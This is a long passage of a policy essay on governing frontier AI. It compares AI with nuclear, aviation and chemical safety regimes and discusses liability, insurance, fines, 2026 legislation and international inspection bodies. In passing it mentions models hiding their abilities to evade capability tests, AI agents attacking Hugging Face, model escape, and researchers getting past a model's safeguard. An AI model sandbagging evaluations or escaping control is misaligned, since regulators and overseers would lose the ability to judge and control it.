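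The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to every American nuclear plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies, who can recognise poor practice that an outsider might miss. INPO gives each plant a confidential rating and discusses the ratings with the industry's chief executives, so a poor rating embarrasses an executive in front of his peers. It can also raise the plant's insurance premium. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could have closed them all.

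Peer pressure sometimes needed help from a government regulator. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing letter about the management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

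Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after 1979. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC also tightened its rules, and the two effects are hard to separate. Both bodies missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

### Conditions that made self-interest useful

Accidents in both industries were hard to hide. A boiler explosion wrecked a building, and the accident at Three Mile Island was on the news within hours. Leaded petrol did far more damage, but it poisoned people slowly, and they usually did not know it was happening.

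Losses must also be small and frequent enough for an insurer to price. A boiler insurer could count explosions and set premiums accordingly, and no single explosion was likely to bankrupt it. Nuclear accidents are too rare and potentially too expensive for that method to work alone. Nuclear operators also had reason to care about one another's plants, because they shared a reputation and could all lose their licences.

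The inspectors also knew what to look for. Engineers understood why boilers burst, and an experienced reactor operator could tell whether a control room was well run. Nobody can yet inspect an AI model and be similarly confident that it will behave safely.

In 1979 most American nuclear operators were local monopolies, so one company could teach another to run its reactor better without losing customers. Frontier AI developers compete directly, and they keep their model designs secret even from some of their evaluators. An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations would need inspectors from outside the rival companies, or strict limits on what the inspectors could tell their employers.

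### How AI compares

| Case | Who bore the risk | How soon harm appeared | Could victims prove the cause? | What changed the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Refinery workers, then everyone near traffic | Months for workers, decades for the public | Rarely, outside the refineries | Clean-air rules and catalytic converters |
| Ford Pinto | People in the car | Immediately after a collision | Usually | A federal standard, lawsuits and a recall |
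| Boeing 737 MAX | Passengers and crew | 17 months after the first commercial flight | Yes | Grounding, then a new law |
| Mortgage ratings | Investors, homeowners and taxpayers | About one to two years | Often, but suing the raters was difficult | A market collapse, then partial reform |
| Steam boilers | Workers, passengers and neighbours | Immediately after a failure | Usually | Insurers' inspections, then state laws |
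| Nuclear power | Workers and neighbours | Hours for an accident, years for any cancers | For an accident, but rarely for a cancer | Mutual inspection and stricter regulation |
| Frontier AI | Potentially everyone | Minutes to years, depending on the harm | Sometimes | Some voluntary pauses so far |

AI does not closely match any one of these industries, because it can do several kinds of harm. If a swarm of agents shut down a hospital's computers, the damage would be as obvious as a boiler explosion, and investigators might trace it to a developer. The harm from AI fraud is more like that from leaded petrol, since a victim rarely knows whether AI was involved. An industry that responds well to obvious harm could still ignore harm that is hard to trace for decades.

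Frontier developers also share a reputation to some extent, but the attack on Hugging Face does not seem to have hurt even OpenAI's business much, and no government shut the industry down. So far, AI developers face a much weaker form of the threat that united nuclear operators in 1979.

### How far to trust the comparisons

These cases are a biased sample. People remember the Pinto and the 737 MAX because something went wrong, or seemed to, and few historians write about a company that postponed a launch and then had no accident. Suppose companies launched 1,000 risky products and 14 ended in disaster, 10 of them after a hurried launch. If 200 of the 1,000 launches were hurried, 5% of the hurried launches ended in disaster, compared with 0.5% of the others, so haste was very dangerous. But if 700 were hurried, the rates are 1.4% and 1.3%, and haste made almost no difference. Someone who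 studied only the 14 disasters could not tell which was true.

A fairer test would be to choose the industries first and then count both their disasters and their safe launches. Even this would miss harm that nobody noticed. In 1950, for example, almost anyone who examined leaded petrol would have considered it a success.

The successful examples are a biased sample too, because INPO is famous for having worked. The American chemical industry started its own safety programme, Responsible Care, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In a 2000 paper, the business researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared its members with other chemical companies and found that the members had reduced their pollution more slowly. The programme had no real penalties at the time. A shared reputation may therefore not be enough to motivate companies that can benefit from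 it without improving their own safety.

Some AI harms could also be harder to reverse. Regulators grounded every 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and the EPA could reduce the lead in new petrol but not repair the damage already done to children. In both cases, people learned from early deaths and prevented later ones. That method fails if the first serious AI accident is also the worst. The need to act before there is proof of harm may therefore be greater for AI than the older cases suggest, although they are not evidence that such an accident is likely.

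Another difference is that AI executives warn the public about their own product, whereas the lead industry denied the danger and Boeing concealed MCAS. Warning about a danger does not always make a company more careful. In 2004, executives at Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, recognised that many of its loans could have "catastrophic consequences", according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, but the company kept making them.

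AI executives have also given most of their warnings before anyone could sue them for a catastrophe. Companies have more reason to deny a danger once there are victims, because an admission can then be used in court. Talking about AI risk in general is much easier than publishing a damaging test result. Boeing could have truthfully said that flying is risky while hiding how long its test pilot took to respond. Comparing AI developers with Boeing would require knowing what the developers' own tests found and whether they told regulators before release.

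## Liability, insurance, national regulation and voluntary pledges

A country can try to change developers' incentives without waiting for other countries to agree. It can make developers compensate people they harm, tax them for the risks they take, fine them for breaking rules, or forbid them to release dangerous models. It can also ask them to make voluntary safety pledges.

### Making developers pay for harm

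Liability makes developers pay for some of the harm they cause others. This gives them a financial reason to work out how to make AI safe, so a government that relies on liability does not need to know how. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, modelled a lone developer and found that charging it for all the harm it does to others would lead it to test and release its model exactly as society would want. This result requires that the developer can pay and that it judges the risk as society does. Choi and colleagues recommend less than full liability because the developer in their model, unlike this one, cannot charge users the full value they get from the product.

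Liability has support in both American parties. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration had embraced it as a way to enforce AI safety. According to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. This matters because if an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, that company usually has no contract with the agent's developer.

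A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply to developers who knew or "had reason to know" of an agent's hacking abilities. The second condition matters because a law that punished only actual knowledge would reward developers for not testing. But a court would have to decide which safeguards were reasonable for a technology that changes every few months.

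Bankruptcy and the difficulty of tracing harm both limit what liability can do, and each makes the other worse. If victims can trace only a quarter of the harm to the developer, a court could restore the incentive to prevent harm by awarding four times the damage in the cases it sees. A developer that had done $10 billion of traceable harm would then owe $40 billion, which makes bankruptcy more likely.

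### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could solve part of the bankruptcy problem because the developer pays before the accident. In the earlier example, the liability that would give the developer the right incentive was about $333 billion, far more than it could pay. If the law required the developer to insure for that amount, a 1% chance of an accident would add at least $3.3 billion to its premium. It would gain only $2 billion from early release, so it would wait. Compulsory insurance would also stop the most careless companies from going without cover, as some boiler owners did.

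AI developers may have difficulty finding an insurer. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from the policies they sell to companies. AI catastrophes, like nuclear accidents, are too rare to price from past claims, and one faulty model could harm thousands of policyholders on the same day. An insurer that underestimates the losses might go bankrupt along with the developer.

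The American nuclear industry pools the risk of accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator must buy private insurance, and all operators must contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than the policy covers. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to watch one another. However, the Act caps what the industry owes, so the public would bear the remaining cost of the worst accidents.

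### Why a tax on risk can fail

Economists often recommend a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax on an activity equal to the harm it causes others. Guerreiro and colleagues' main result is that such a tax fails for AI if developers are more optimistic than the regulator and the regulator cannot tell how optimistic they are.

A tax that the developer pays after the harm has the same weakness as liability. Suppose a model could do $500 billion of damage and the developer could pay for all of it. A regulator who puts the chance of that damage at 1% calculates an expected tax of $5 billion. A developer who sincerely puts the chance at 0.1% expects to pay only $500 million, and so releases the model to earn $2 billion.

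The regulator could instead collect the tax before release and base it on its own estimate of the risk. This fixes the final decision to release, because the regulator can effectively ban any model it considers harmful by setting a tax that takes all of the model's revenue.

The tax still fails at an earlier stage, when the developer tries the model on a limited group of users. In the economic model, the chance that a trial with *m* users reveals the risk is (*m* / *κ*)^*α*, where *κ* is the number of users that would reveal it for certain and *α* is less than 1. The developer weighs what it expects to gain later from this information against the cost of exposing one more user now. Its preferred trial size is proportional to *Λ*^(1/(1 − *α*)), where *Λ* is the ratio of gain to cost. An optimistic developer expects good news, so it overestimates the gain. If *α* is 0.5, a developer that expects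 twice the gain chooses a trial four times as large.

A higher tax on optimistic developers would correct this, but the regulator would have to know which developers were optimistic. If it asked, every developer would claim to be pessimistic to pay less. A single rate would suit the average developer but be too low for the most optimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator control the number of users instead of prices. In the first stage, it either allows full release or limits the developer to a trial with a certain number of users. In the second, it looks at the results and either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. The regulator needs only its own estimate of the risk. An optimistic developer will use its whole quota but cannot exceed it. The policy also works if the developer could not pay for the harm.

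The proof defines the best outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too fearful, the policy will hold back useful models, and a developer that knows better can do nothing about it. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works better when developers know much more than regulators and the two largely agree. Their 2026 paper has not been peer reviewed, and its conclusion differs from that of a 2023 version, in which they found that neither required testing nor approval was enough alone, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome.

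A more serious problem is that harm in the model grows with the number of users, so a small trial is nearly harmless. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no outside users. To guard against that kind of accident, a regulator would have to approve the security of the developer's laboratory before the trial began. If the harm is irreversible, the regulator in the model can only allow or forbid the release.

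### When a fine deters

A government can impose a fine before anyone gets hurt, so the evidence it needs is of a broken rule and not of an injury. A company that cares only about money will obey the rule if

chance of detection × fine > gain from breaking the rule

The European Union's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer has a turnover of $70 billion and would gain $2 billion by skipping a required safety test. The largest possible fine is $2.1 billion. If the chance of detection is 50%, the expected fine is $1.05 billion, so the developer gains by breaking the rule. To deter it, the regulator would need to raise the chance of detection above 95%, or the law would need to allow a fine above $4 billion, about 5.7% of turnover.

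The Act's fines are an even weaker deterrent for a fast-growing company because they are based on the previous year's turnover. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue is about $138 million. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was earning that much in less than a day.

However, the European Commission, which has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, has powers stronger than fines. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. If a fifth of the developer's $70 billion in annual sales came from the EU, losing that market for a year would cost it $14 billion in sales. A 50% chance of this loss would probably deter the developer, provided it believed the Commission would take away a product that many European businesses use.

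Penalties vary greatly among American proposals. Two House members published a draft law in June 2026 that would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). At that rate, a single violation would have to continue for 2,000 days to cancel out a $2 billion gain. The draft would do more to raise the chance of detection, by requiring large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems.

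The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is at the other extreme. It would let the government dissolve a company that broke the law. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* says the bill calls this the "corporate death penalty". For the shareholders of a company worth $1.75 trillion, even a 0.12% chance of dissolution would outweigh a $2 billion gain. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, so executives could not rely on the company's bankruptcy to protect them. But a government may not dare to use very harsh penalties against a company on which much of the economy depends.

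### American law at the end of 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers. The Illinois law requires outside audits, which make breaches easier to find. No comparable federal law exists. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no part of the House's main AI package had reached a vote of the full chamber.

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In Utah, a Republican legislator's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill passed a House committee without opposition, then died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White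 House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Companies complain that they cannot follow fifty sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's assumptions and that most of the sum is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

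The FRONTIER Act, the leading federal proposal on catastrophic risk, would require independent audits and incident reports. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the act would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That power would cover laboratory tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

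The original bill would have blocked many state rules. Trahan, one of its two sponsors, now wants it to override only state laws that are weaker than the bill, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) calls "floor preemption". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but Trump can still veto their bills. The Sanders-Casar bill is even less likely to pass. Besides its penalties, it would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in the outgoing Republican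 Congress.

### Pledges and proposed supervisors

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies promised to maintain internal safety controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, so the fine in the deterrence condition is zero. The accord can change behaviour only through reputation. An honest auditor might still help companies that would be careful if they knew their rivals were too, but each company chooses its own auditor, as banks once chose their rating agencies.

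Hassabis's proposal also starts with voluntary cooperation. He wants a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers under powers delegated by the state. Developers would at first share their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them would become a condition of selling in the United States, according to TechCentral. Most of the board would be independent of the industry. A single compulsory body would prevent developers from choosing a lenient tester, but it would still depend on the industry for funding.

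The body would decide which models count as "frontier" by their scores on selected tests instead of by compute. Test scores track capability more closely, but a model that hides its abilities could score low enough to escape the rules. Hindustan Times' *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely* notes that evaluators rarely check for this systematically.

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objects that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". He argues that international financial standards worked because countries that ignored them faced real penalties. Hassabis expects his scheme to become compulsory, but the voluntary period would cover the years when he thinks AGI may arrive.

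Amodei wants something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has since given members of Congress. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control.

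A judge would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but a court hearing takes time, and a swarm of AI agents could spread in hours. Anthropic's plan would exempt companies with at most $500 million a year in AI revenue and at most $1 billion in AI research spending. This partly answers the complaint that safety rules protect large companies from smaller competitors. The exemption would leave a gap if a small company cheaply copied a dangerous model.

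| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | European Commission, within the EU market |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Nobody |
| Hassabis's standards body | Proposal | The body, once its tests are compulsory |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress, under revision | The commerce secretary |
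| Sanders-Casar bill | Before Congress | A new federal department |

### The order that took two models offline

The American government has already stopped two models without any of these new laws. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the commerce secretary placed them under export controls after researchers at Amazon found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the researchers had simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that in one case it wrote a program that could exploit them.

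The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide for 18 days because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic disputed the danger and showed that less capable rival models could do the same thing.

The case shows that one government can act within days and with worldwide effect. The threat of losing a new product overnight gives a developer a strong reason to test its safeguards before launch. But the incentive is crude without a published standard, because a careful company cannot know how to avoid an order. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the government could now use export controls against any company that became "inconvenient".

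The White House has not settled on a policy for new models either. In May, one of its economic advisers compared a possible system for clearing models before release to the review of new medicines, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Trump's senior AI adviser later told the Financial Times that there would be no such regulator for AI.

### Whether national rules are enough

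The best argument for relying on national rules is that developers want access to large markets. If a country's safety rules cost a developer $2 billion a year, but it earns $5 billion a year in profit there, it will comply. It may then sell the same safer model everywhere, because maintaining two versions is expensive. Hassabis thinks other countries will accept American rules to keep access to American technology and customers, and that one day even China might.

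Small countries have much less influence. If the developer earned only $500 million in the country, it would leave. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's plan also gives African governments no seat on the body that would decide which models reach them. A rule that protects Americans might also protect Kenyans, but Kenyans could not vote to change it.

A government can use market access to control what a developer sells, but not what it does in a laboratory abroad. A developer could train and test its models in a permissive country and sell only the approved ones in strict countries. If its agents escaped during a test, they could attack computers anywhere. Moving is expensive because a frontier developer needs huge data centres and scarce staff, and California's law has not driven OpenAI or Anthropic out of San Francisco. But that law mostly requires companies to publish and report information.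 A law that could halt a training run for six months would give them a much stronger reason to build their next data centre elsewhere.

Some developers also do not need the market. Zhipu, a leading Chinese company, publishes its model weights, and no government can recall them once they are published. Its founder argues that broad access makes AI more secure. Hassabis wants his tests to apply to open models and Chinese ones, but has not explained how an American body would make Chinese developers take part.

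How much an American law could reduce the risk depends on the size of America's lead. If the most dangerous models come from American companies, such a law could control most of the risk, and the main obstacle is that Congress has not passed one. If Chinese models are only a few months behind, as Amodei says they sometimes are, the same law would delay the risk only briefly.

A small lead also makes the law harder to pass, because each government fears that restraint would let the other overtake it. Congress can settle a similar contest between U.S. states by setting a minimum standard for all of them, but no legislature can do that for the United States and China. Either country could still act alone if it thought the danger to itself was great enough. A government that would slow down only if its rival did too needs evidence of what the rival is doing, and national law gives it no right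 to inspect foreign laboratories.

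## How existing international inspection bodies work and where they have failed

National law does not let a government inspect a laboratory in another country, but a treaty can. States have allowed international inspectors to count their nuclear material and watch the destruction of their chemical weapons. They have also let outsiders review their aviation regulators and their rules against money laundering. None of these inspectors can force their way into a building. If a government refuses entry, they can report the refusal, and other governments decide how to respond.

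| Body | Legal basis | What it examines | How a state can refuse | What can follow a violation | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Its 1957 statute and agreements with 191 states | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it | Stay outside the main treaty, leave it, or reject individual inspectors | A report to the UN Security Council | €172 million a year for safeguards |
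| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 | Weapons stocks and chemical plants | Stay outside the treaty or leave it | Loss of voting rights, or a report to the UN | €80 million a year, 500 staff |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Treaty in force since 1975 | Nothing | Not applicable | A complaint to the Security Council | A handful of staff |
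| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | A 1989 decision by the G7 countries, with no treaty | Rules against money laundering and terrorist finance | Decline to cooperate and risk being listed | A public listing that makes banks wary | A small secretariat in Paris |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Chicago Convention of 1944 | National aviation regulators | Declare that its rules differ from the standard | A public warning, after which other states may restrict its airlines | Over C$100 million a year, mostly for other work |
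| Interpol | A constitution adopted in 1956 | Nothing, but it circulates police information | Ignore a request | No penalty for ignoring a request | Over €150 million a year |

### The Baruch Plan

The first proposal for controlling nuclear technology was far more ambitious than any of these bodies. Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented it to a UN commission on behalf of the United States in June 1946. It called for an international authority to own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with uranium mines.

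The scientists and officials who developed the idea doubted that inspection alone would work. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so an inspector at a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. If only the international authority could legally run such plants, a plant run by anyone else would be a violation whatever its purpose.

Baruch added that violators must face punishment and that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It was also building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. The commission approved the plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

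Historians disagree about whether a better offer could have succeeded. Stalin might have rejected any plan that let foreigners inspect Soviet industry. But the American offer asked him to stop developing a bomb while the United States kept its own for an unspecified time. Countries negotiating over AI could have the same dispute, since the leading country will want inspections in place before it slows down, and the others will want it to slow down first.

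### How the IAEA counts nuclear material

President Eisenhower proposed a weaker body in 1953, and the IAEA began work in 1957. Most of its inspections are now carried out under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let the IAEA check all their nuclear material, and in return they can obtain civil nuclear technology. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their weapons and choose which of their sites inspectors may visit. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

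The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, start with accounting. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what they measure:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships out 380 kg. It should have 120 kg left. If inspectors find 112 kg, 8 kg is missing.

A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. The figure is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Some critics think these amounts are too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

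Accounting works less well at large plants. A 1% measurement error is 4 kg at a plant that handles 400 kg of plutonium a year, but 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, at one that handles 8,000 kg. Inspectors therefore also seal containers and install cameras. According to the Daily Herald, IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon.

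In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about 11 days per site. The IAEA budgeted about €172 million for safeguards in 2026, roughly what Anthropic earned in a day in the third quarter of that year.

Even this budget is insecure. The EU complained that members had not paid €124.2 million of their dues for 2025, nearly a third of the total. Dues pay for inspections, but the IAEA increasingly relies on voluntary contributions to improve its equipment and methods, according to its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*. Nuclear technology changes slowly enough for inspectors to manage with this funding. An AI inspectorate would have to replace its tests every few months and compete with frontier developers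 for staff.

### What Iraq hid

Iraq joined the NPT and let the IAEA inspect the material it declared. Inspectors visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found nothing wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a secret bomb programme that employed thousands of people. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no right to enter before the war.

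In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that requires states to declare more of their nuclear work and lets inspectors visit more places. Inspectors can also take dust samples, which may reveal secret enrichment. They can enter a site with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes only two, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. They used this power 183 times in 2018.

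States can choose whether to accept the protocol. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had brought it into force, according to the IAEA. Accepting it does not immediately allow the IAEA to conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. For 2024, the agency could reach that conclusion for only 75 states. For another 61 that had accepted the protocol, it could reach it only for the material they had declared, according to an IAEA summary republished in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025).

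Inspectors can do much more when a government wants them to succeed. South Africa secretly built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. It later opened its records, and the IAEA found no sign that any weapons material was missing.

Governments can also ignore a correct result. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and they found no such programme either.

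### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea let inspectors in for the first time in 1992. Their samples suggested it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to see two suspicious sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal in 1993 and agreed the next year to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel and new reactors.

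That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

The IAEA detected the problem 14 years before North Korea's test, so detection was not the main failure. The treaty lets a state leave with three months' notice, and the state keeps the knowledge and equipment it acquired as a member. China protected North Korea from the harshest sanctions, and a war could have killed huge numbers of people in South Korea. An AI agreement with a similar exit clause would let a country benefit from its rivals' restraint and leave when it was ready to overtake them.

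### Iran and the loss of access

Iran has stayed in the NPT but keeps inspectors away from most of its nuclear sites. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. In 2023 it rejected several experienced inspectors, as Davenport reported in *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* (2023). States may legally reject inspectors, and the IAEA's board took no action that November.

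On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

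Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. This stockpile contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, although Iran would normally enrich it further to make bombs. The IAEA no longer knows where the stockpile is. It also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*.

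In September 2026 the IAEA board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The vote came 15 months after Iran was found in breach. Russia and China voted against the referral, and either can veto new sanctions. Ali Vaez, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

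Two months later, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. In the previous quarter they had inspected only Bushehr, an undamaged power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

Iran says inspectors cannot return while it is under threat of attack. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* notes that the war of February 2026 also began a day after an IAEA report, this time about activity near the bombed sites. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said the IAEA probably wanted to see the damage to judge how well American weapons had worked.

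The timing doesn't prove that the reports caused the attacks, since Israel and the United States have their own intelligence and had wanted to stop Iran's programme for years. But a government that fears an attack has good reason not to tell inspectors where its most valuable equipment is. An AI agency could face the same problem. If it reported that a laboratory was close to a dangerous capability, a rival might sabotage the laboratory.

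### Chemical weapons

The OPCW has had more success than the IAEA at getting rid of weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watch. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline.

The OPCW also inspects private chemical companies, because many industrial chemicals can be used to make weapons. Each member state passes a law that makes its companies admit the inspectors. Large chemical companies helped design the system, partly to protect their trade secrets. They also had a financial reason to want their governments to join, because the treaty restricts trade with non-member countries in the most sensitive chemicals.

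Any OPCW member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state at short notice. The accused government can't refuse, but it can cover equipment or papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The Executive Council can block a request only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

No state has ever used this power to demand an inspection of another. A government that demands one may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that. If an AI agency could make surprise visits only when one government accused another, governments might be just as reluctant to make accusations. The agency could avoid this problem by choosing some sites at random.

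Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries destroyed most of them within a year. But it had not declared everything, and its forces went on using sarin and chlorine. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation into who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

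OPCW members then voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and Russia could not veto that decision. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for using poison gas. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 invited inspectors back, and the OPCW said there might be more than 100 undeclared sites.

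Removing the 1,300 tonnes was still an achievement, but it happened while the United States was threatening force and Russia was pressing Syria to cooperate. Once Russia began to protect Syria from further investigation, the inspectors could establish what had happened but could not stop it from happening again.

### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but created no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused has a veto if it is a permanent member.

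The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to investigate, and they learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

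States spent years negotiating an inspection system for biological weapons, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories without catching cheats. It was partly right, because a state can grow bacteria for weapons in the same equipment that makes vaccines, and can destroy the evidence quickly. AI inspectors would have a similar problem, since a developer can use the same computers to train a dangerous model or a harmless one.

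### Lists, audits and police notices

The FATF has no treaty and no power to fine anyone, but governments take its opinion seriously. Teams of experts from several countries assess each country's anti-money-laundering rules. Countries with serious weaknesses that agree to fix them go on a "grey list", and the worst offenders go on a "black list". Banks then check transactions with listed countries more carefully or avoid them.

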